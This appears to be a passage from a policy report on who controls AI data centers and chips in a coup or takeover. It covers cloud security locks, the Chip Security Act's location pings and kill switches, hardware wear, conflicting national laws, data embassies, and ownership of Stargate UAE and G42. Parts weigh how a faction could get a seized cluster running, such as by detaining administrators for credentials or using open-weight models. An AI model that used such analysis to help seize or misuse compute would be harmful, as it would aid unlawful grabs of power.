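Suppose a faction occupies the 100-megawatt facility from the earlier example. It holds the building, the grid connection and 124,000 H100e of chips, but the chips belong to a foreign cloud company that has locked its accounts.

The first obstacle is the firmware, the low-level software that starts a server and its components. Large cloud companies add security hardware, such as Google's Titan chip, that checks the firmware's digital signature before a machine starts, to protect against tampering by suppliers or intruders. Amazon says its Nitro servers give no one, including its own staff, a way to log in to the underlying host and read a customer's memory. Amazon designed this to reassure customers, but it also means that a technician at the site may have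 no such login to hand over, even under threat of force.

Encryption protects the stored data. The keys are usually kept in a separate service, and some customers hold them outside the provider's cloud. An administrator can disable a key within seconds or minutes, which is enough to prevent someone who has only the disk from reading the data. Deleting a key can take longer. Amazon's key service, for example, imposes a wait of at least seven days in case the customer has made a mistake.

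Encryption is much weaker protection when the operator cooperates with the faction. S&P Global notes that a government may compel a provider to keep the service running while giving access to decrypted data. Confidential computing protects data inside the processor while programs use it. S&P Global considers this a more complete solution, but says it adds complexity and isn't available everywhere.

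Cutting the power is the faction's fastest way to stop other people's work, but it can erase what the faction would need to continue that work itself. Chips and servers lose the contents of their memory when they lose power, including the decrypted model and the running programs. To restore them, the machines have to restart, unlock their disks and get permission to join the cluster.

Even with access to the machines, the faction couldn't run a model without its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. Copies of a released model's weights may still be at many sites, so the protection depends on the keys and on whether the developer can withdraw them in time.

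The faction could instead use an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. S&P Global notes that any competent technical team can deploy and modify Linux and Kubernetes, and it lists open-weight models from Meta and Mistral as alternatives to services from closed developers. Software is therefore the easiest missing piece to replace. The operator's credentials and the people who know how this cluster fits together are much harder to replace. No public case shows how long an outside team would need to get a large, locked AI cluster doing useful work again, so estimates of days or of years would be guesses.

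If a domestic company operates the machines and its administrators live in the capital, the faction can detain or persuade them and may get a working cluster the same day. In that case, it makes little difference whether the chips came from California.

A foreign operator can stop or redirect a data center's work as long as its connection lasts, and it can refuse to restore the accounts afterwards. But it cannot remove the chips from the building, so it has a reason to negotiate before locking anyone out.

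### Location checks and remote disabling

Eight members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025, to stop AI chips from being smuggled to China. The bill would require the chips to have technology that can verify their location before they are exported (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

The most demanding method in the bill is a ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. The time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

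distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, counting the trip both ways. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. This timing method fails if somebody copies the chip's secret key.

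Developers have already demonstrated checks based on delay with Nvidia's H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026). In its September 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, CSET, a Georgetown University research center, judges a central ping system backed by physical inspections to be the most robust and feasible option. CSET expects the system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a feasible but not trivial cost. It also warns that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

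Other critics doubt the whole approach. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the proposal does not fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia may have been more positive in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, described the company's reaction to MIT Technology Review. Foster said Nvidia representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. The company already sells a related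 tool, Fleet Intelligence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) says that the tool, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor chips across data centers and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

The bill has since become softer in some respects. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. It would accept periodic audits at the customer's site as one option. Rehman objects that an owner could move incriminating chips before a scheduled audit, and argues that inspectors should come at random or with very little notice. The objection is sound if audits are the only check.

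By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills headed for the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the Trump administration to remove or weaken the chip export provisions. They seem to have failed so far. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip export bills, presumably the same three, to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

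Remote disabling goes further than location checks, and the Chip Security Act does not require it. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill forbids mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area. But the clause it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring them.

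Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that built-in switches would give hackers and hostile governments a new weakness to exploit. Such switches are also a serious concern in a domestic takeover, since a faction that captured the government or company controlling them could disable chips worldwide. Supporters of stronger controls have treated disabling as a later step. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow chips remotely, once chips had the necessary mechanisms.

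Location checks would do little against a domestic faction. If a junta took over a data center in the approved country, the chips would remain where their export licences required them to be. A ping could show that the site was still online, but not who was directing its work.

### What wears out when outside support ends

Credentials expire first. Amazon's temporary credentials for programs and staff who take on a particular role last at most 12 hours, after which a program has to obtain new ones. Certificates, which machines use to prove their identity to each other, last longer. Under industry rules, public web certificates issued since March 2026 expire after at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in March 2027. Operators set their own schedules for internal certificates. A site with a working local certificate authority can renew them, but a site that depended on a foreign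 one would lose more services as each certificate expired.

The hardware lasts much longer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on training a large model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips. It attributes 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to faulty chip memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year. The true loss was probably lower, because some chips work again after a reset.

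At that rate, a hall with 124,000 H100s would lose around 11,000 in the first year if nobody could supply replacements, leaving more than 90% of its chips. The loss of usable capacity could be greater, since eight H100s typically share a server and technicians may have to remove the whole server to deal with one bad chip. But staff could keep machines running for a while by taking parts from others.

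For a large training run, frequent faults matter more than the slow loss of chips. If all 124,000 chips worked on one job and failed as often as Meta's, faults would interrupt the job about every 25 minutes. Meta's software handled nearly all of its interruptions automatically, and only three required significant work by staff. A faction without that software, or without people who understood it, would struggle to train a large model even on working hardware. It could run an existing model much more easily, because one broken server need not stop the others.

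The rest of the site needs ordinary industrial maintenance. Technicians have to replace filters and check the coolant every few months, and lead-acid backup batteries generally last three to five years. Local contractors can do much of this work. If the site has no spares, replacement pumps and power equipment designed for one model of rack may have to come from abroad.

A machine keeps running without software updates, but known security flaws accumulate from the first month. New models may also need newer drivers, the software that lets programs use the chips. A cluster that does not grow falls behind as others build more. If one had stayed the same size through 2025, its size relative to OpenAI's would have fallen by more than three quarters, even if nothing broke. These problems would hardly matter to a faction that wanted the machines only for the first weeks of a coup, but it would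 face expired credentials on the first day.

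## Whose orders must the owner and the operator obey?

A data center's owner and operator must each obey the government of the country where the site is located, and usually also the government of the country where its own headquarters is. If the two governments give opposite orders, the company can't obey one without breaking the other's law. The host country can enforce its order against the building, the machines and the local staff, while the home country can enforce its order against the head office, which often holds the credentials.

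### Two legal claims on one facility

The host country's claim rests on the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate conduct on its territory or with substantial effects there. A data center in Frankfurt therefore has to follow German law whoever owns it. The home country relies on the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues call the operator a jurisdictional "hook", because a government with no claim to the site can still give orders to the firm that runs it. They add that the country whose residents' data is on the machines may also make a claim. American companies run about half of the recorded data center investment outside the United States, so overlapping claims are common.

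Subsidiaries complicate the nationality principle. A company generally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, and cloud companies often run foreign sites through local subsidiaries, which are then nationals of the host country. The parent company's home government can usually avoid this problem by giving its order to the parent, which controls the subsidiary. Some American sanctions, including those on Iran, also apply directly to foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control.

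Both principles concern the right to make rules. Neither allows a state to send its police into another country without that country's consent.

### What each government can enforce

The host government can search the site, seize the servers and arrest the people who work there. It can also apply pressure less directly, through regulation, land rights and partnerships. *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers* (Hajjaji, 2025) explains that data center operators in Saudi Arabia must register with the telecoms regulator, and that rules of this kind can require cybersecurity audits and minimum standards of physical security. Most data center developers in the region hold long-term rights to use the land instead of owning it outright. If a sovereign wealth fund is a partner, key operating decisions may also need the state's consent.

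Local hiring rules could matter more in a takeover than any of these. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates require companies to employ their nationals, including in a growing number of technical and managerial jobs, and Hajjaji notes that the penalties can include suspension of a business licence. The rules are meant to create jobs, but if they lead an operator to give local staff administrative credentials, whoever controls the police could obtain those credentials.

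The home government can fine the parent company, prosecute its executives, freeze its bank accounts and refuse licences for its next shipment of chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026), American export controls cover advanced chips, high-performance servers and some technology for training models. They can also restrict a transaction because of who the customer is or what it intends to do. A company can be liable if it was aware of a "high probability" of a forbidden use, even without actual knowledge. A bill before Congress would raise the civil penalty per violation from just under $375,000 to the greater of $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. If the $2.6 billion of servers and networks in the hypothetical 100-megawatt facility counted as one transaction, the maximum penalty under the bill would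 be over $10 billion.

Suppose the host government orders the foreign cloud company at that facility to keep serving the defence ministry, and the company's home government orders it to stop. Staff at head office can lock the ministry's account within minutes, and the host's police cannot reach them. The police can, however, detain the local manager and keep the hardware. Most hyperscalers have far more business at home than in any one foreign country, so they would probably obey the home government and accept the loss. A smaller operator with most of its machines in the host country might well obey the host government instead.

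Companies plan for this conflict. Hajjaji writes that they may keep chip procurement in an American parent to retain control over compliance, which also keeps purchasing records and the vendor relationship out of the host country's reach. Export licences can add further conditions, as those for chips in the UAE do.

The nationality principle also matters if the faction is in the home country. A faction that unlawfully took over the US government could give orders to the head offices of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and through them affect machines in dozens of countries. A count by location would miss that foreign capacity. Executives, courts and employees might resist, but host governments could do little to stop a head office that complied.

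### Laws that follow data abroad

The best-known American law of this kind came out of a drugs investigation in which a judge approved a warrant for data that Microsoft controlled but stored on a server in Ireland. In July 2016 an appeals court held that the law then in force did not require Microsoft to hand over the data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), some providers then refused court orders for data stored abroad, even when the investigation concerned American citizens and crimes inside the United States.

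Congress responded in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act). The Supreme Court had been about to decide the Microsoft case, but it ruled on April 17 that the new law had made the case moot, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* recounts. The law's central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*, requires a provider to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are.

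The Act applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, which includes a cloud company renting out AI chips. What a company must disclose depends on which data it controls, so a colocation firm with no access to the servers would have little to disclose. A cloud company could hold customers' logs and training data, and perhaps model weights. If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the cloud company can hand over only encrypted files that nobody but the customer can read. Investigators need a warrant for the content of communications, and American courts must have jurisdiction over the company.

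This provision covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data, but not computing with it. A prosecutor could not use it to stop a customer's training run or to obtain time on a cluster in Ireland. Even with a lawful copy of a model's weights, the government would need other chips to run the model.

The Department of Justice says the CLOUD Act only clarified an established principle, and it names 16 other countries that claim similar powers. The department has an interest in making the law look ordinary, but the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its members to be able to compel companies on their territory to disclose data they control, with no exception for data stored abroad. The department concedes that companies may have to choose which country's law to follow. European data protection law, for example, generally does not recognise a foreign court's order to hand over personal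 data unless an international agreement supports it. The CLOUD Act allows the United States to sign agreements that remove such barriers for investigations of serious crime. These agreements let a provider comply with a qualifying foreign order without breaking American law, but they don't require it to.

Richardson and colleagues say that Chinese law, like American law, compels the country's companies to give the government data wherever they store it. The broadest Chinese provision is Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 35 of the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data for national security or criminal investigations. Article 36 forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official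 approval. A Chinese cloud company could therefore face the same dilemma as Microsoft if an American court demanded data stored in Shanghai.

China's Data Security Law, like the CLOUD Act, is about data. The National Intelligence Law's duty to assist is vaguer, and Chinese officials could conceivably read it to require a company to provide computing time or suspend an account. How far the duty applies to foreign subsidiaries is disputed, and its use is mostly secret. A Chinese company's dependence on the government at home may matter more than the law's wording.

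Governments that want to stop computation have better tools than data access laws. Sanctions can bar a company from serving a customer, and export controls can cut off chips and support. The US directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 was an export control measure. The rules on remote access are less settled. Morgan Lewis reports that proposed legislation would expand regulators' authority over it, which would significantly affect companies that rent out computing.

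Orders to run a particular program are rarer. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government contracts for national defence, but nobody has tested whether this could secure time on American-run machines abroad. Many host countries can requisition private property in an emergency, which would let them legally take the building and the chips, but a foreign head office may still refuse to unlock the chips.

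### What a foreign owner gets when the host takes the asset

Foreign ownership may entitle the owner to compensation if a host government seizes a data center, but the owner rarely gets the machines back. More than 2,600 investment agreements are in force worldwide, according to *AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide for investors by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Most bilateral investment treaties require a state that expropriates a foreign investment to pay prompt, adequate and effective compensation. A state can expropriate an investment without using force. A tribunal found that Peru had indirectly expropriated a Canadian company's silver mine by revoking the decree behind it after local protests. A host that cancelled a data center's permits could face the same finding.

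The investor brings the claim to an international tribunal instead of the host state's courts. The tribunal usually awards money rather than ordering the state to restore a permit or reverse a law. A state may also defend a seizure under a treaty's security exception, and some of these exceptions let the state judge its own security needs.

Such cases are slow compared with the life of an AI chip. In 2011 Germany decided to speed up its exit from nuclear power, which forced the Swedish company Vattenfall to close two plants early. In March 2021, ten years after the decision, Vattenfall settled for €1.425 billion, about a third of the €4.3 billion it had claimed. The racks at Lake Mariner are on a five-year lease. Compensation that took ten years would arrive after two such leases had run out, and whoever took the chips would already have used them during their most valuable years.

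States usually pay arbitration awards. Quinn Emanuel cites a study of awards under ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, which found that states complied voluntarily or settled in about 90% of damages cases with a known outcome. Many of those states wanted foreign investors to come back. A junta that expected to hold power briefly, or already faced sanctions, would have less reason to pay. An investor with an unpaid award has to find state property abroad that serves a commercial purpose, because courts generally won't seize embassies or other official property. Franz Sedelmayer, a German investor who won an award against Russia, spent more than a decade trying to collect and recovered only part of the money.

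Some owners have no investment treaty to rely on. As of 2025 the United States had no bilateral investment treaty with Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Malaysia or India. An American company could hold its data center through a subsidiary in a third country that had a treaty with the host state, but it would have to do so before a dispute was foreseeable, and the treaty might exclude shell companies. Lenders and chip lessors would also need to check whether a treaty covers them. A purely domestic owner normally has no investment treaty claim against its own state, so a faction that seized a local company's chips would not face even this delayed cost.

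### Data embassies

Two governments can agree in advance to limit the host country's authority over a data center. Estonia and Luxembourg did this first, signing an agreement in June 2017 for a "data embassy", a space in a Luxembourg data center where Estonia keeps copies of important state records. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets, including the land, business and population registries and the court files. These backups would let the Estonian state continue after a disaster at home, and have little to do with AI compute.

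The *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (Chambre des Députés, 2017) protects the hardware as well as the data. The premises are exempt from search and requisition, and no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval, though the agreement presumes that approval in a fire or similar emergency. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process. Luxembourg must guard the premises as well as it guards its own. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and either country can end the agreement with 24 months' notice.

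Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* defines a data embassy as a data center in one country under the legal jurisdiction and control of another. This definition is too strong for the Luxembourg case, where Luxembourg's law still supplements international and European law in interpreting the agreement. The government's explanatory note says that the site is not an embassy under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations and that the agreement gives no immunity to individuals. Luxembourg's police could therefore arrest a technician on the way to work, even though they could not search the servers. Monaco opened a similar "e-embassy" in Luxembourg in July 2021, according to Luxembourg.public.lu's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

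Saudi Arabia proposed to offer such arrangements much more widely. Its telecoms regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law on April 14, 2025, and took comments for a month. The name is misleading, since AI appears only in the title, as O'Connell, in *KSA*, points out. A "hub" would be a data center, or a physically separate part of one, where foreign law applied to some or all of what happened inside. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) distinguishes three types:

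| Type of hub | Who uses it | Where foreign law applies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government only | The whole hub | Treaty with that government |
| Extended | A private operator and its subscribers | The operator's services | Treaty with the foreign government |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider based in Saudi Arabia | The customers' content | Saudi approval of the foreign state; no treaty needed |

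A private hub's treaty would set immunities for staff as well as premises, data and technology, which is more than Luxembourg gave Estonia. A virtual hub would offer much less protection. Out-Law's *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains that the customer's home courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the software and data stored there. The draft law does not appear to extend this to the provider's chips, so Saudi authorities would presumably keep their ordinary powers over them. They could also act against content they reasonably considered harmful to the kingdom or another state.

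These arrangements limit the host country's claim but not that of the operator's home country. If a German company used a virtual hub run by an American cloud company's subsidiary, Saudi Arabia would defer to German courts, but American investigators could still ask the parent company for data under the CLOUD Act. The UAE has a similar problem. The Emirati technology group G42 offers "Digital Embassies" based on agreements between governments, and its subsidiary Core42 provides the operational layer. A guest country's law may govern the data there, but an Emirati company would still have much of the practical control.

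Access to American chips was one attraction of the Saudi plan. EnterpriseAM, citing Bloomberg, reports that data embassies could give the United States control over computing power in the kingdom and help keep that power from China. Computer Weekly reports that analysts expected the proposed law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted chips. But Nvidia announced a deal for 18,000 of them in May 2025, before the kingdom had enacted the law, which may have made it less urgent.

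Saudi Arabia has not enacted the law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as a draft that is not in force. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists several new Saudi AI policies and consultations but does not mention it.

### Would the promises bind an unlawful government?

Under international law, a treaty still binds a state after its government changes, even if the new government took power unlawfully. The United Nations' International Law Commission also holds that when an insurrection succeeds, the state is responsible for what the rebels did before taking power. A junta that broke into a data embassy would therefore put its country in breach of its treaty obligations.

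Iran's revolution shows how little practical protection a treaty can give a foreign site. Militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, nine months after the revolution, and the new government endorsed the occupation. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran remained bound by its diplomatic treaties and had to free the hostages and return the building. Iran released the hostages only in January 1981, after a negotiated deal that included the return of frozen Iranian assets, and it never gave the building back. Iran's assets abroad influenced it more than the judgment did. A server hall would be unlikely to have more protection than an embassy with diplomats inside.

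The Saudi draft would be weaker still, because a new government could lawfully end the arrangements. The Council of Ministers could terminate any hub agreement to protect national security or sovereignty, and a faction that controlled the council could use this power. The council could also terminate an agreement if diplomatic relations with the guest country ended, so a guest country that broke off relations in protest at a coup would give the new rulers a legal ground for closing its hub.

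Protections would continue for a transition period after termination so that users could move their data elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, the bilateral agreement would set the length of this period for private and extended hubs, while virtual hubs would have, for example, 120 days. Out-Law describes 120 days as the minimum for all hubs. A faction that ignored the transition period would face only a legal claim.

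The Estonian agreement is more useful against a takeover in the guest country. A junta in Tallinn could demand the servers, but it would have no police in Luxembourg to seize them. If the agreement ends and nobody can identify Estonia's authorised representative, Luxembourg must protect the data and equipment as it does its own archives and hand them only to a "legal representative" of Estonia. The agreement does not define that term, so Luxembourg would probably have to decide whom it recognised as Estonia's government.

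## Who controls the American-operated campuses in the Gulf?

OpenAI and Oracle are due to run Stargate UAE, a large AI cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, but they won't own the buildings and probably won't own the chips. The buildings and chips are likely to belong to G42, an Emirati AI company that the country's national security adviser controls. The cluster would count as Emirati by location or ownership, and as American by operator or user.

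The Gulf also has two simpler arrangements. Amazon owns and runs its own data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain wants to own large clusters itself.

### Who does what at Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the UAE attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Stargate UAE is planned as its first gigawatt. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists the partners as G42, Oracle, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Under the deal, the UAE also invests in Stargate data centers in the United States.

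Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* reports that G42 is paying for the buildings and has said that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data center. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips.

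| Role | Party | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and presumed building owner | Khazna, part of G42 | UAE |
| Chip owner | Probably G42 | UAE |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| User | OpenAI | United States |
| Chip vendor | Nvidia | United States |
| Export authority | US Commerce Department | United States |

It is less clear how the partners will divide the work of operating the campus. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it "in partnership with several US companies", so G42 could be an operator too. In a press release carried by AAP, *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 said its own compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the advanced chips it had permission to buy.

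Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that G42 screens customers, workers and visitors at its existing data centers, bars Chinese nationals from working there, and keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that hackers can't use one to reach the other. G42 also collects data on everything that happens inside, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model. If G42 does the same at Stargate UAE, it will be able to monitor the cluster's work even if only OpenAI and Oracle can direct that work. In their announcements, the partners don't say who will hold the administrative credentials or whether any of those people will work in the UAE.

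### How big the cluster is, and whether it is running

Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold about 253,000 H100e and cost $7.6 billion. It projects 2.02 million H100e at the full gigawatt, around January 2028, for $37.9 billion. Compute would grow eightfold on five times the power because later chips do more work per watt. The finished cluster would have more compute than OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025.

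When OpenAI announced the project, it expected the first 200 megawatts to open in 2026. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Abu Dhabi's sovereign investor Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June 2026 the expected date had slipped to some time before the end of the year, which would still meet OpenAI's original target, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

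On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI listed the site as under construction, with no working capacity. It projected a start on December 1, but based that date on a satellite image from November 2025, which showed two partly built halls. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman that was more than a year behind schedule. The Abu Dhabi halls looked three to six months behind the Ajman building but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both to open in December 2026. The image also predates the war with Iran. The first halls may have begun operating by now, but there is no public confirmation.

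The January 2028 date is more speculative. Meeting it requires eight more 100-megawatt halls, and Epoch AI saw no clear sign in the 2025 image that work on them had begun. Until the machines are on, an analyst should count Stargate UAE as zero under every attribution rule and list the 2.02 million H100e separately as planned capacity.

### What Washington attached to the chips

American officials had doubts about G42 because of its ties to China. According to a Financial Times report recounted in Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026), US intelligence assessed in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei that helped improve Chinese air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting the company on its trade blacklist.

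G42 chose to align with the United States. It cut ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor, and removed Huawei equipment from its operations. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. According to The Next Web, Microsoft said the deal was backed by a first-of-its-kind binding assurance agreement with the American and Emirati governments, and it gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. G42 also moved work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's influence over G42's own clusters is weaker than its control of Azure, because an audit can uncover misuse but can't stop a machine from running.

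The May 2025 framework between the US and the UAE reserved the new campus's compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and the two governments agreed to tighten checks on who the customers are. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* gives the reported quota as up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year until 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and most of the rest would go to American companies' operations in the UAE.

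Current-generation chips have about 2.5 times the rated speed of an H100, so G42's 100,000 chips a year would equal about 250,000 H100e, almost exactly what the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE need. The other 400,000 chips would equal about a million H100e. On these numbers, American companies would own four fifths of the new compute in the UAE, even though the best-known cluster there would belong to an Emirati firm.

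The licences favoured American companies even more at first. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commerce Department approved several billion dollars' worth of chips for American customers, including Oracle. None of the chips were for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

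G42 got its approval in November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce cleared the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for it and the same number for Humain (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). 35,000 chips would provide about 88,000 H100e, or twice that if the department was counting modules with two processors each. In either case, G42 would have needed more to fill the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI considers it possible that Oracle buys some of the cluster's chips, which would make part of the cluster American-owned too.

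### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department replaced much of this case-by-case licensing with a list of approved recipients, which Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a licence? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | None |
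| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | No, but the department will "favorably review" applications | None |
| State-owned corporations, government contractors and other companies | No, unless the department adds them to the list | None |

The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and all the end users are on the list. G42 can therefore import chips for OpenAI without a licence, but not for an unlisted Emirati bank. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) adds that chips for companies with headquarters in China still need a licence. The licence requirement also covers transfers inside the UAE, so G42 can't lawfully sell its chips to an unlisted local firm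 without American permission, though a faction that seized the chips could ignore this requirement.

The approval for the armed forces could matter more in a domestic takeover than the approval for G42. If the UAE's military bought and ran its own cluster, no American operator could lock anyone out, and whoever commanded the military would control the machines, staff and credentials. There is no public evidence that the military has ordered such a cluster, but the rule lets it do so without a licence, and that permission has no end date.

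Under the rule, the US government also loses a regular opportunity to refuse exports. Licences for G42 had been contentious inside the government, and a former Commerce Department official said there would now be no room for that debate (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The UAE has joined a group of countries that includes NATO allies, and it is the only one in the group that belongs to none of the international export control regimes.

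Under the rule, G42's approval ends automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. The department says G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. The Commerce Secretary would decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Losing the approval would affect new deliveries and transfers, but the rule has no provision for taking back chips that G42 already has.

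Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what it means to become a US company. G42 executives have explored selling a majority stake to American companies, and another option, according to The Next Web, is to establish a new company in the United States, but they have not decided. A company called G42 USA already exists. It was incorporated in Delaware in January 2025, according to filings reviewed by The National (2025).

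If a new parent company in Delaware satisfied the Commerce Department, an analyst who went by headquarters or ultimate parent might have to count every G42 chip as American instead of Emirati, even though the chips' location, guards and staff would stay the same. Selling a majority stake to American companies would change more, because the new owners could appoint managers and decide who holds the credentials. A dataset that recorded only the owner's nationality would treat the two cases alike.

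Washington has also sought to monitor the clusters. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let American officials confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of export rules. After a meeting with Emirati officials in March, the State Department said more cautiously that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" such a system, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). If the system works, American officials could learn within days that a new group was using the chips. They could not use it to stop that group, and people in control of the site could disconnect it.

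### An owner who is also the security chief

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls and chairs G42. He is also the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairman of the emirate's council on AI and advanced technology, and the president's brother.

In the hypothetical 100-megawatt facility, a government that wanted the building owner's help had to order, persuade or threaten a separate firm. In Abu Dhabi, the senior security official also heads G42, so he would not need a court order to send guards to the site or have G42's engineers open a server hall. G42's other investors include Microsoft, Mubadala and the American private equity firm Silver Lake, but minority shareholders could do little to stop him.

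This concentration of roles removes a safeguard, though it is not evidence of a plan to misuse the clusters, since the UAE is a federation of monarchies in which ruling families lawfully hold such posts. A private owner might refuse a security service's unlawful order, or at least delay it and consult a lawyer, and employees might hear of the dispute. If a ruling circle decided to override the constitution, it would already have G42's buildings, power supply and chips. A rival faction would first have to displace Sheikh Tahnoon, but it would then gain a technology company along with a security post.

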